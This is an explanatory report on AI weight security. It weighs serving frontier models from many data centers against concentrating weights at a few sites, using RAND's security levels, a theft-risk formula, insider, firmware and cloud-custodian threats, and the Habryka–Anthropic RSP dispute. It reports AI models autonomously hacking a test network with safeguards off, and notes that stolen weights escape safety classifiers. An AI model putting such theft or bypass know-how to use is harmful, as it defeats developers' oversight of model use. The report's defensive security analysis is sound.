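# Serving frontier AI models worldwide or keeping their weights at a few sites

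## Why serving a model puts its weights in many places

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the use of their most capable AI models over the internet. A customer sends a question to a data center, and a computer there sends back an answer. The customer never receives the model, but the computer needs it to answer, so the developer has to place a full copy in every data center that handles requests. A developer with customers on several continents may use many data centers, some of them owned by other companies. Each then holds a file that cost a great deal to make and that anyone who copied it could use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, advises developers to gather all copies into a limited number of closely watched systems. How closely a company can follow that advice and still serve customers worldwide is far from settled.

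### What a machine needs before it can answer

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can have a trillion or more weights. Inference, or serving, means running the trained model. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) describes how a language model first processes the whole prompt and then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

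Each new token requires another pass of calculation through the model, so the weights have to sit in the fast memory attached to the accelerators, the specialized chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic. A copy on disk has to be loaded into that memory first, and according to *FlashBoot* (2026), a paper on loading weights faster, serving cannot begin until the last byte has loaded. Systems that save memory by swapping models in and out as requests arrive take longer to respond. In one experiment in *Potential Applications of HBF in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), loading models on demand accounted for most of the wait for the first token, and the loading delay disappeared only once the memory could hold all the models at once.

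A site serving a mixture-of-experts model needs the whole file, even though the model uses only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, for each token. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights) and activates 32 billion of them per token, choosing 8 experts out of 384, according to its Hugging Face page. The next token may use a different eight, so the operator keeps all 384 loaded.

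The other design splits the model into slices held on several chips, which *WarmServe* (2025) describes as the usual practice for large models. Operators keep the slices close together for speed. Putting half in one city and half in another would, in principle, leave a thief at either site with only half the model, but it would slow the output. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports tests of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on servers with eight accelerators each. For a single request, one server produced 183 to 271 tokens a second, depending on the length of the input, while two servers sharing the model produced 150 to 174, even with fast links between them. If the round trip between the two halves took 50 milliseconds, every token would have to wait for it, and the system could produce at most 20 tokens a second unless it guessed several tokens ahead.

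The copy in memory also has to be readable. A developer can encrypt the weights on disk and in transit, but ordinary chips compute on unencrypted numbers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable states, calls for tamper protection around the processor cores and the accelerator memory because data there is unencrypted during computation. Some newer chips let fewer people look inside, but they still hold a readable copy.

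### Replicas, sites and custodians

A replica is one full set of a model's weights, loaded into accelerator memory and answering requests. It may occupy one server or several. A site is one data center, or a cluster of adjoining buildings, inside a single security perimeter. Cloud companies sell capacity by region, a named service area that can contain several sites, so a list of regions understates the number of buildings. A model's serving footprint is all the sites where it is loaded for inference. The custodian is whoever physically controls the machines, which may be the developer or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

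An illustrative calculation, with round numbers, shows how these quantities relate. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the developer stores each in one byte. The weights then take up 1 terabyte. NVIDIA sells a server, the DGX B300, whose eight accelerators have 2.3 terabytes of memory between them, so one server can hold a replica and still have more than half its memory free for the running state of users' conversations, which competes with the weights for space. Suppose also that each replica produces 10,000 tokens a second, counting all the users it is serving at once, and that the world's customers together want 10 million tokens a second. Then

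$$\text{replicas} = \frac{\text{total demand}}{\text{capacity per replica}} = \frac{10{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} = 1{,}000.$$

*Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (2026) uses the same division to calculate how many replicas to run, provided the system spreads requests evenly among them.

The throughput figure is the least certain of these inputs. In LMSYS's tests on an older, weaker chip, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model produced 4,670 tokens a second per server. The smallest setup used two servers, so a replica produced about 9,300. NVIDIA's *AI Inference* page lists 70,326 tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model, on a single B300 server, but that test was offline, meaning all the work was available at the start and no user was waiting. On a much larger machine, NVIDIA recorded 2.49 million tokens a second offline and 1.56 million in the test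 that imitates live traffic. At 70,000 tokens a second per replica, the example would need about 140 replicas instead of 1,000.

Replicas can also be bigger than a server. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in half a byte each, so its weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes. They would just fit in the server above, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* page lists a recommended setup of 64 accelerators or more. Operators who follow that recommendation run fewer, larger replicas.

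None of this fixes the number of sites. NVIDIA's server draws 14.5 kilowatts, so a thousand of them draw 14.5 megawatts before cooling and other overheads, and one large data center can supply that. The developer in the example could put all 1,000 replicas in one building. It could equally put 250 in each of four, or 20 in each of fifty. The customers would get the same number of tokens, and the same thousand readable copies would exist. Demand sets the number of replicas. The number of sites and the number of custodians are things the developer chooses, within whatever limits power, chips, law and customers' patience impose. (With a hundred times the demand, the same arithmetic gives 1.45 gigawatts, and the supply of power in one place starts to make some of the choice for the developer.)

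In practice, there are more copies of the weights than the formula gives. Demand varies through the day and replicas take time to load, so operators prepare for busy periods in advance. *WarmServe*, for instance, loads weights into idle GPUs before an expected rush. Each site normally also stores a copy of the weights for starting new replicas. Even a site with only a few replicas therefore needs a stored copy, the keys to decrypt it, and staff or contractors with access to the machines.

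Developers have so far chosen to spread their models across different hardware as well as different locations. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to have partnerships with all three big American cloud companies. Governments have also begun to take an interest in these decisions. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the location of frontier AI infrastructure as a strategic choice and no longer only a commercial one, and examines which workloads belong in which countries and on what conditions.

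### What a thief would gain

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the product of the training run without paying for it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. To use the weights, according to RAND, the thief also needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

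In the example above, a thief would need only one server, not a thousand, to run a replica of the model. At 10,000 tokens a second, that replica would produce 864 million tokens a day, or roughly 650 million words. That is plenty for a criminal group or a weapons program, but far too little to compete with the developer for customers.

When weights leak, the loss of control matters more than the financial loss. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by a co-leader of the industry task force behind the draft standard, ranks the lost intellectual property below two other consequences: whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training, and the developer no longer has any say over who uses the model or for what. The protections around a commercial service, such as filters on dangerous requests and the power to close an account, run on the developer's machines and don't cover a leaked copy.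 A leak also can't be undone. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently; its references are to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that weights can reveal some of the technical innovations that went into them.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a snapshot, without the training data or the next version, and it loses value quickly because the field moves fast. If the developer has already published the weights, guarding particular copies is pointless, as RAND says outright. A model no better than one anybody can download is hardly more worthwhile to guard. The argument about sites therefore concerns models well ahead of the public ones, for as long as they stay ahead.

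### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

How much protection a model's weights need depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 study sorts attacks into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them, and pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. The descriptions below follow the full definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

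| Attacker class | Effort comparable to | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers seizing an opportunity | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
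| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

OC4 and OC5 operations differ partly in frequency. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount an OC4 operation more than a hundred times a year, whereas an OC5 operation is a rare national project. The higher security levels are also defined in weaker terms. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

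The levels are based on expert judgment, drawn from about thirty interviews as well as workshops and published cases. The experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were working on SL3.

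In RAND's description of SL5, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world "except for production use", which is what customers pay for. RAND called for more research on how to run production models at SL5. A year later, Thiergart listed whether inference was possible at all at that level as an open question. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that it is possible in purpose-built facilities, which developers could start building with proven technology, but that the restrictions on these facilities make them unsuitable for general use. Developers currently have no ready-made design for a worldwide consumer service with SL5 protection.

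### The case for few sites

According to the argument for concentration, a developer should still run the thousand replicas of its most capable model, but keep them at a few heavily guarded sites, under as few custodians as possible, and route the world's requests there. The argument depends on four premises.

1. **Each added site or custodian adds theft risk.** A new building brings new guards, technicians, suppliers and network connections, and a thief has to succeed at only one of them. The thousandth replica in a building that already holds 999 adds much less.
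2. **Distance costs users little.** If a customer in Singapore hardly notices whether the answer comes from Singapore or from Oregon, the developer gives up little by closing the nearer site.
3. **Capacity and law permit few sites.** The developer must be able to find enough power and chips in a few places, and the countries where its customers live must allow their data to travel there.
4. **No cheaper protection does as well.** Perhaps hardware that hides the weights from the machine's operator, or a cap on how much data can leave a building, could make fifty sites as safe as three. Or the developer might keep the best model at home and send only smaller ones abroad. If any of these works at lower cost, concentration loses its point.

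The first premise provides the benefit of using fewer sites and the next two limit the drawbacks, so the size of each effect matters as much as its direction. A site that slightly raises the risk of theft might be well worth keeping if it spares millions of people a noticeable wait. The answer may also depend on the attacker. Closing forty sites removes forty sets of employees whom a crime syndicate could bribe, but a state willing to spend a billion dollars on one operation may care less how many sites there are. The following sections test the premises in order, starting with whether an extra site makes theft more likely.

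## Whether each added site raises the risk of theft

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so forty sites should be riskier than three. How much riskier depends on how the thief gets in. Each added site gives a thief more technicians to try to bribe, but it makes little difference to one who has a password that works at every site.

### What RAND advises about copies

The advice to gather copies together comes from RAND's 2024 study, for which RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, and the others were government and industry security specialists, independent AI experts and two people who study insider threats. RAND also listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to a model's weights, ranging from unpatched software to military takeover. It included most of them because their use in real attacks is documented, and a few on the experts'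 word alone. The experts then helped score how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker.

RAND's SL2, the security level meant to stop opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, includes centralizing all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. RAND calls this critical because many other controls depend on it. For example, a security team can't log access to a copy it doesn't know about. One of RAND's 38 attack vectors is the extra, less secure copy, such as a backup or a file left over from training. If one exists, a thief can take the weights from it however well the developer guards the other copies. RAND's examples come from outside AI. Uber kept backups of user data in a less secure environment, where attackers found them, and a thief took a laptop with records on 17.5 million people from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. AI developers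 have had stray copies too, and closing a serving site would not remove them. In 2025 Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

RAND's advice concerns systems more than buildings. At SL2, RAND accepts ordinary cloud providers' data centers as physically secure. SL3 calls for "a small number of centrally managed locations", allows at most 20 people to make copies, and requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new one. SL4 permits several protected setups, each with its own copy and each anywhere from one device to a whole data center in size. RAND suspected that standard cloud service couldn't meet SL4, which requires at least a separate room for the developer's machines. Forty sites may be more than a "small number", but a developer that ran them well could still apply most of these controls. It would have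 to repeat them at each site, including SL3's two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines and its frequent sweeps for intruders.

SL5, the highest security level, exempts production use from its network isolation. For that use, RAND proposed sealing the weights inside tamperproof devices that could run the model but never output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and it expected a commercial service to need many of them. Its plan for serving models at SL5 therefore relied on securing each device rather than on keeping fewer copies.

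The experts largely agreed on the SL2 measures, including centralization. They agreed much less about how feasible it was to break in physically or recruit insiders, the attacks for which the number of buildings matters most. Nearly all considered insiders a serious risk, but they disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

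### A formula for the total risk

Suppose that each site has a probability *p* of losing the weights in a given year to an attack that works only at that site. Suppose also that there is a probability *c* of losing them to an attack that would work however many sites there were. With *n* sites, the weights stay safe only if the shared attack fails and every single site holds out, so the probability of theft is

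$$P = 1 - (1-c)(1-p)^n.$$

The table uses a shared risk of 5% a year. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Yearly risk particular to each site (*p*) | Total risk with 3 sites | Total risk with 40 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8% | 36.4% |
| 0.1% | 5.3% | 8.7% |

If each site carries a 1% risk, closing 37 of the forty removes most of the total risk. If each carries 0.1%, closing them lowers the total by 3.4 percentage points, and most of what remains is shared risk that closing sites doesn't reduce. In the table, a developer that starts with forty sites at 1% can lower its total risk to 7.8% by closing 37 of them, or to 8.7% by keeping them all and making each one ten times safer. On these numbers the two policies are nearly equivalent, so the choice between them depends on cost.

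No source gives the real values of *p* and *c*. RAND's feasibility scores don't supply them, because they rate a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. A high score also means only that the attack would bring the thief closer to the weights, without necessarily obtaining them. RAND notes that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than one. The same arithmetic applies to sites.

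The formula treats all sites as equal, but real sites differ. If 39 sites each have a 0.1% risk of theft, the total risk is about 3.8%. Adding one site with a 5% risk raises the total to about 8.6%, so that site contributes more than the other 39 together. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 makes the usual version of this point, that the weakest chip or building holding the weights sets the security of them all. If anything, this understates the risk, since the better sites add some of their own. An attacker who can compare sites before choosing will also go for the weak one, which raises its risk further. A developer with forty sites might therefore achieve more by finding and closing the worst two or three than by a general reduction.

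The formula also assumes that the sites are independent, but they aren't. A failed break-in at one building may put the others on alert, which lowers the total risk. If several sites use the same guard company, a thief who corrupts it gets into all of them, so some of the risk that seemed specific to each site is shared.

### Attacks on a particular building

Physical intrusion is the clearest example of a risk that comes with a site. RAND's examples include a data facility in Chicago where robbers overpowered the guard and took servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. At a bank in London, attackers posing as night cleaners attached devices that recorded what employees typed. Encryption doesn't fully protect against intruders, because they can plant a device that captures the keys when an authorized person later uses them. According to RAND, if a building is easy to enter, a capable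 adversary can anonymously hire local criminals to break in, at almost no risk to itself.

The risk of theft also depends on the host country. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. Most of RAND's analysis assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but RAND warns that organizations will have a much harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

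In colocation, several companies rent space for their servers in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that a foreign intelligence service can easily get in by having a company rent the next rack. Landlords rarely publicize who their tenants are. Short-term local contractors also constantly swap servers and parts in these buildings. A tenant or technician with regular access could plant a listening device nearby, or replace a component with one altered to send data elsewhere. Flaws in shared systems, even those that run the cooling, sometimes let one tenant see into another's computing environment.

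Shah and Feldman report no case of anyone stealing a frontier model this way, so their argument concerns the opportunity for theft. Their figures also suggest that a developer can often avoid the problem. Colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, so most capacity is in other kinds of building. A company that needs three large sites can probably take over whole buildings. That will be harder if it wants sites in forty cities, because vacancies are close to zero and tenants have to accept whatever space is available.

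A developer starts with the locations it can control best and accepts more compromises at later ones, so the fortieth site is likely to be worse than the third. IAPS expects energy and permitting constraints to push many new AI data centers outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. Shah and Feldman also think tampering is much easier overseas. If *p* tends to rise with each added site, the formula understates how much a developer gains by giving up the last few, because it uses a single average value for *p*.

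### Attacks that work at every site

Other attacks don't depend on how many sites hold the weights. An attacker who steals the login of an engineer with access to the whole serving system can reach the weights at any site. Such an attack can also start outside the developer. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's vendors, and from there it could reach 366 companies. An AI developer that relied on a service like Okta would be equally exposed with three sites or forty.

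Sites also share a point of failure in their serving software, because a developer generally runs much the same programs everywhere. RAND cites a flaw in TorchServe, a program for serving models, that let outsiders run their own code on the server. It also reports that attackers used several flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, to compromise models and reach sensitive data.

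Firmware is the built-in code that starts and controls the hardware, below the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, rank tampering with it among the most significant threats to AI data centers. Malicious firmware can survive even if the operating system is completely reinstalled. They give particular attention to the small management processor on each server's main board, which lets administrators control the machine remotely even when its main system is off. If a supplier ships servers with a compromised processor, every site that buys the same server receives it. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study of centers used for training, calls this management layer a "blast radius multiplier" because a breach there can spread across a whole cluster.

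A risk shared by all sites can become specific to one. When someone discovers a flaw in shared software, every site is exposed until its operator installs the fix, and the site with the slowest operator is exposed longest. RAND's SL3 allows seven days for critical updates to production systems. That deadline is harder to meet at forty sites with different hardware and different operators than at three, so the flaw can remain at one neglected site after the others have fixed it.

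Delivering the weights also carries both a risk shared by all sites and a risk that grows with each one. Every site needs each new version, so whoever controls the delivery system can reach all of them. Each added site also means more transfers and network links to guard. Guo and Tomlinson warn that connecting data centers exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic. They are writing about training runs that span several centers and need constant, very fast links. A serving site needs a new copy only when the model changes, so the added exposure should be smaller, though not zero.

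### What AI-assisted hacking changes

Software can now do some of the attacker's work. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated network, which had stronger controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

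The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Frontier developers do have people watching their networks, so we can't infer from the test how often such an attack would succeed against one. But it is clear enough that the threat is growing. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

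The more obvious effect is on shared risk. When an AI system finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, every site that runs the software has that flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". Suppose this sort of progress raised *c* from 5% to 20% while *p* stayed at 0.1%. The total would be 20.2% with three sites and 23.1% with forty. Closing 37 sites would still lower the total by about three points, but it would not reduce the 20% shared risk.

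Site risk may rise too, because every site has its own small mistakes, such as a forgotten test server or a badly configured firewall. A human team has to choose which sites to spend months on, while an automated attacker can search them all. At $50 an attempt, trying all forty sites would cost $2,000. Even if attempts on well-defended networks cost a hundred times as much, the total would be $200,000, well within the $1 million budget RAND assumes for a crime syndicate. The number of sites then matters more than it did when attackers had to choose among them. The developer can run the same search on its own sites first, and it already knows where they all are.

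AI helps attackers less with physical tasks, such as walking past a guard or swapping a part in a rack. It could help them deceive a site's staff, since RAND noted in 2024 that language models were already automating targeted phishing messages. Most of the recent evidence, though, is about software, and much of the software is the same at every site. A developer worried mainly about AI-assisted hacking would do better to fix the weaknesses its sites share than to close some of the sites.

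### Whether fewer sites make bigger targets

Serving the whole world from only three sites could also make theft more likely, because everyone who wants the weights would know where to find them. FAI describes frontier training centers as an unprecedented concentration of value that attracts capable states and sophisticated insiders, and three giant serving sites might attract them too.

For theft, the comparison with training centers is only partly right. A training center also holds data, algorithms and unfinished models. A serving site mainly offers the thief the finished weights, and it offers the same file whether it runs 25 replicas or 333. Moving replicas from small sites to large ones doesn't make the prize at the large ones any bigger. (A saboteur would see it differently, because disabling one of three sites takes out a third of the service. Outages belong with the question of capacity.)

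A harder problem is that the formula keeps *p* the same at three sites as at forty, which amounts to assuming that attackers do less work in total when there are fewer sites. They might instead divide the same total effort among whatever sites exist. If risk is proportional to effort, a 1% risk at each of three sites then corresponds to a 0.075% risk at each of forty. The total is about 3% in both cases, so closing sites would not reduce it.

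Which assumption fits depends on the thief. Each site creates an opportunity for local burglars and for its own staff, such as a technician with debts, and closing the site removes that opportunity. A state running one large operation against one developer is closer to the fixed-effort case. It will choose a target from whatever sites exist, and it will still have a thousand specialists working on the operation if there are fewer sites. The extra-site premise is therefore more plausible for criminals and insiders than for the most capable states.

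Using fewer sites has some value even against a state attacker. The weakest of three carefully chosen sites is probably better than the weakest of forty. An attacker's extra effort at each site also brings diminishing returns, since a second team attacking the same building faces guards whom the first may have alerted. The risk at each site would have to rise from 1% to about 12.5% to cancel the benefit of going from forty sites to three. The developer can also concentrate its defenses. If it staffs two checkpoints at every site around the clock, forty sites need 80 posts and three need six, and it could spend part of the savings on better guards.

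Closing a site doesn't eliminate all the insider jobs there, because the thousand replicas from the earlier example need about the same number of repairs wherever they are. Suppose, for illustration, that every site needs ten people with access regardless of its size, plus one more for every five replicas. Forty sites then need 600 people and three need 230. The number of insiders falls by much less than the number of sites, and each remaining site has more of them than before. Larger teams do make some precautions easier. RAND's SL5 forbids anyone to work on the system alone, a rule that is simpler to follow with a full night shift than with one technician on call. An engineer at the developer's headquarters who is authorized to copy the weights is equally dangerous however many sites there are.

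Some risks affect all of one company's sites but no other company's. A cloud provider's administrators may be able to reach machines in all of its buildings but none in a competitor's. The formula can include this risk with an extra factor of (1 − *q*) for each custodian, where *q* is the yearly chance of a theft through that company's own systems or staff. With forty sites at 0.1% each, the same 5% shared risk, and three custodians at an illustrative 2% each, the total risk is 14.1%. Closing 37 sites and keeping one with each custodian would reduce it to 10.9%, while moving all forty sites to a single custodian would reduce it to 10.6%. If 2% is roughly right, the number of companies holding the weights matters about as much as the number of sites. However, how much access a cloud provider's staff can get to a customer's weights is disputed.

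## Cloud partners as holders of the weights

When Amazon or Google runs another company's model in its cloud, it owns the machines that hold the readable weights, employs the technicians who repair them and decides who may enter the building. The developer can restrict its own staff's logins and write security terms into the contract, but it has to trust the cloud company about what happens to the machines themselves. The formula for total risk included this as *q*, the yearly chance of a theft through a custodian's own systems or staff, but the 2% used there was only illustrative. The fullest public argument about the real risk concerns Anthropic, which sells its Claude models through all three big American clouds and has also promised to protect the weights from certain kinds of thieves.

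### Where customers can reach the models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February lists its models and the services that offer them. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both available through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, as well as directly from Anthropic. Both models were capable enough for Anthropic to require its stricter weight protections, so it was offering its most sensitive models through its partners' clouds.

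A model sold in four ways may have fewer than four custodians. A developer that sells directly may still rent its machines, so a request sent straight to Anthropic can be processed in a cloud company's data center. In that case the direct service may add sites without adding another company to trust.

The most closely guarded copies in the inventory are those of Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic trained further for national security work. They run on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work inside an accredited network. In February, the most capable of them was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was older than the models on general sale. Anthropic said it did not monitor how people used Claude Gov, so it relied on others to notice problems.

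Google's Gemini provides the opposite extreme. Google offers it on machines in customers' own buildings, which makes each such customer a custodian.

In 2023 OpenAI said that it shared the weights of its most capable models with only one outside company, Microsoft. It has since bought computing capacity from several others, including Oracle and Amazon. The contracts alone don't show what runs on those machines, since OpenAI might use them for training or for smaller models. But if any of these companies serves OpenAI's best models, OpenAI has to trust that company with the weights as well as Microsoft.

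Restricting who may use a model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of machines from which its weights could be stolen. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the later edition, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 only to invited organizations because of its hacking ability. Claude Fable 5, the version for general release, had identical weights but broader coverage by classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights out of a server's memory would therefore have Mythos 5 without the classifiers.

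### What a list of regions shows

Cloud companies publish lists of the regions where each model is available. Whether these lists show where the weights are depends on the type of endpoint, the address to which a customer's software sends its requests. A regional endpoint processes requests in the region the customer has chosen. With a cross-region endpoint, the provider may forward them to any of a group of regions, such as several within the European Union. With a global endpoint, the provider may send them anywhere it has free machines.

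Suppose a provider lists a model in 30 regions but offers a regional endpoint in only six. The other 24 can forward customers' requests, so only those six regions need to hold the weights. That takes six sites if the provider uses one building in each region, or 18 if it uses three. The provider may also keep spare replicas in some of the other 24 regions for busy periods, and customers would have no way to tell. The same list of regions could therefore mean six sites or several dozen.

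A cloud company that lists a model in its catalogue doesn't necessarily run it, either. The company may handle the customer's account and billing while the developer answers the requests from machines elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, sells Claude through Foundry, its catalogue of AI models. If the requests go to machines that someone else controls, Microsoft's technicians can't access the weights.

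To settle the matter, an outsider would need a list of the buildings where the developer loads the weights and the company that controls each one. Anthropic is unlikely to publish such a list, which would also be useful to thieves. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, allows the company to redact details about the organizations it works with.

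### Which thieves Anthropic promised to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. The security part of ASL-3, the level that applied to Opus 4.6, commits Anthropic to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The version in force from May 2025 divided attackers into those this commitment covers and those it excludes, as follows.

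| Attackers | Covered by ASL-3? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized crime, terrorists | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programs using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| State programs that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| Roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks from unknown software flaws | No |
| Insiders without access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
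| Insiders who have standing access to those systems, or can request temporary access | No |

The last exception was new at the time. Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's version history that on May 14, 2025 it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. It had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections that same month and, in its announcement, listed defenses against more sophisticated insiders among the things it would keep improving.

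The amended standard resembles RAND's SL3 but is narrower. SL3 is also meant to stop a disgruntled employee with real access to the system, which Anthropic no longer promises to do.

### Habryka's argument

In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would offer Claude, Oliver Habryka published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), a post accusing Anthropic of breaking its policy. Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He starts from the premise that a developer's weights are no more secure than its computing providers, and argues in four steps.

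1. **Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams.** The policy made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude. Habryka considered whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft might belong to the ten or so exempt groups with state-level resources, and thought not. Their teams would have no state behind them and wouldn't need unknown software flaws, because their employer already owned the machines. If companies like these counted, he added, so would many others, and the total would be far above ten.

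2. **The weights are in the three companies' ordinary data centers.** Habryka inferred this from the many regions where Amazon and Google offered Claude, and from the Microsoft announcement. He thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or tamperproof records of who had touched the machines. Even with cameras, Anthropic would struggle to confirm that they covered the right servers.

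3. **Physical access defeats normal protection.** If a senior executive gave the order, the company's espionage team could alter the access logs, or arrange for a new copy of Claude to start on a machine it had prepared. It could then read the weights out of memory. Habryka pointed to Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which recommends protections that most data centers did not have.

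4. **So Anthropic is not keeping its promise.** At least one of the three companies could take the weights if it chose to, at great risk to its business and reputation.

Habryka's title includes the word "probably", and he didn't think the arrangement was especially reckless. He had long thought Anthropic's security promises were unrealistically ambitious. He was bothered that Anthropic had made a written promise and then, as he saw it, acted as if it had promised something different.

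Region lists can't fully support the step about ordinary data centers, because many of the listed regions may forward requests elsewhere. But Habryka's argument works if even one ordinary building belonging to Amazon or Google holds a copy. Whether there are six such buildings or sixty matters a great deal for the risk from burglars and bribable technicians, but hardly at all for the risk from an executive who can give orders in every one of them.

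The argument is weaker for Microsoft. In a postscript, Habryka wrote that he suspected its data centers were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, so even outside attackers might now be able to reach the weights, but that he was "really not confident" of this. The argument also depends on Microsoft running the machines, which the announcement of a catalogue entry doesn't establish.

The technical claim about physical access is harder to dismiss. Ordinary chips compute on readable weights, and the owner of a machine can attach any equipment to it. Extracting the weights would take more work than "without too much difficulty" implies, because the operator may have split one replica across 8 or even 64 accelerators, and someone would have to collect all the slices and work out how they fit together. But a cloud company that builds its own AI systems employs people who could do that.

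### Clinton's and Karnofsky's replies

Two people from Anthropic replied publicly. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it deployed models, and that cloud environments were "no different". He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named, and that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

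Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the three companies could extract the weights, even with the backing of its senior executives. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 amendment resolved the concern, and added some remarks off the record. But Anthropic can apply the same controls and exclude the same attackers in every data center while a cloud company's leadership remains able to take the weights.

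Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, said the threat Habryka described was out of scope. He also found it hard to believe, because he didn't think these companies had teams dedicated to stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable than it was then. His main worry about the models of that time was that a terrorist or a small group might use them to build weapons. He argued that keeping out most opportunistic thieves was enough to prevent that, and that a theft by Amazon wouldn't add much to the danger.

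Karnofsky's reasoning is sound if the purpose of protecting the weights is to keep them from terrorists. It is less reassuring about the developer losing control of the model, which would also happen if a rival company stole the weights.

### Who counts as an insider

Most of the exchange was about the word "insiders", which Habryka took to mean Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors. The five to fifteen people he had consulted all read it the same way. He argued that if anyone with access to a machine counted as an insider, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executive of a rival company and still comply with its policy.

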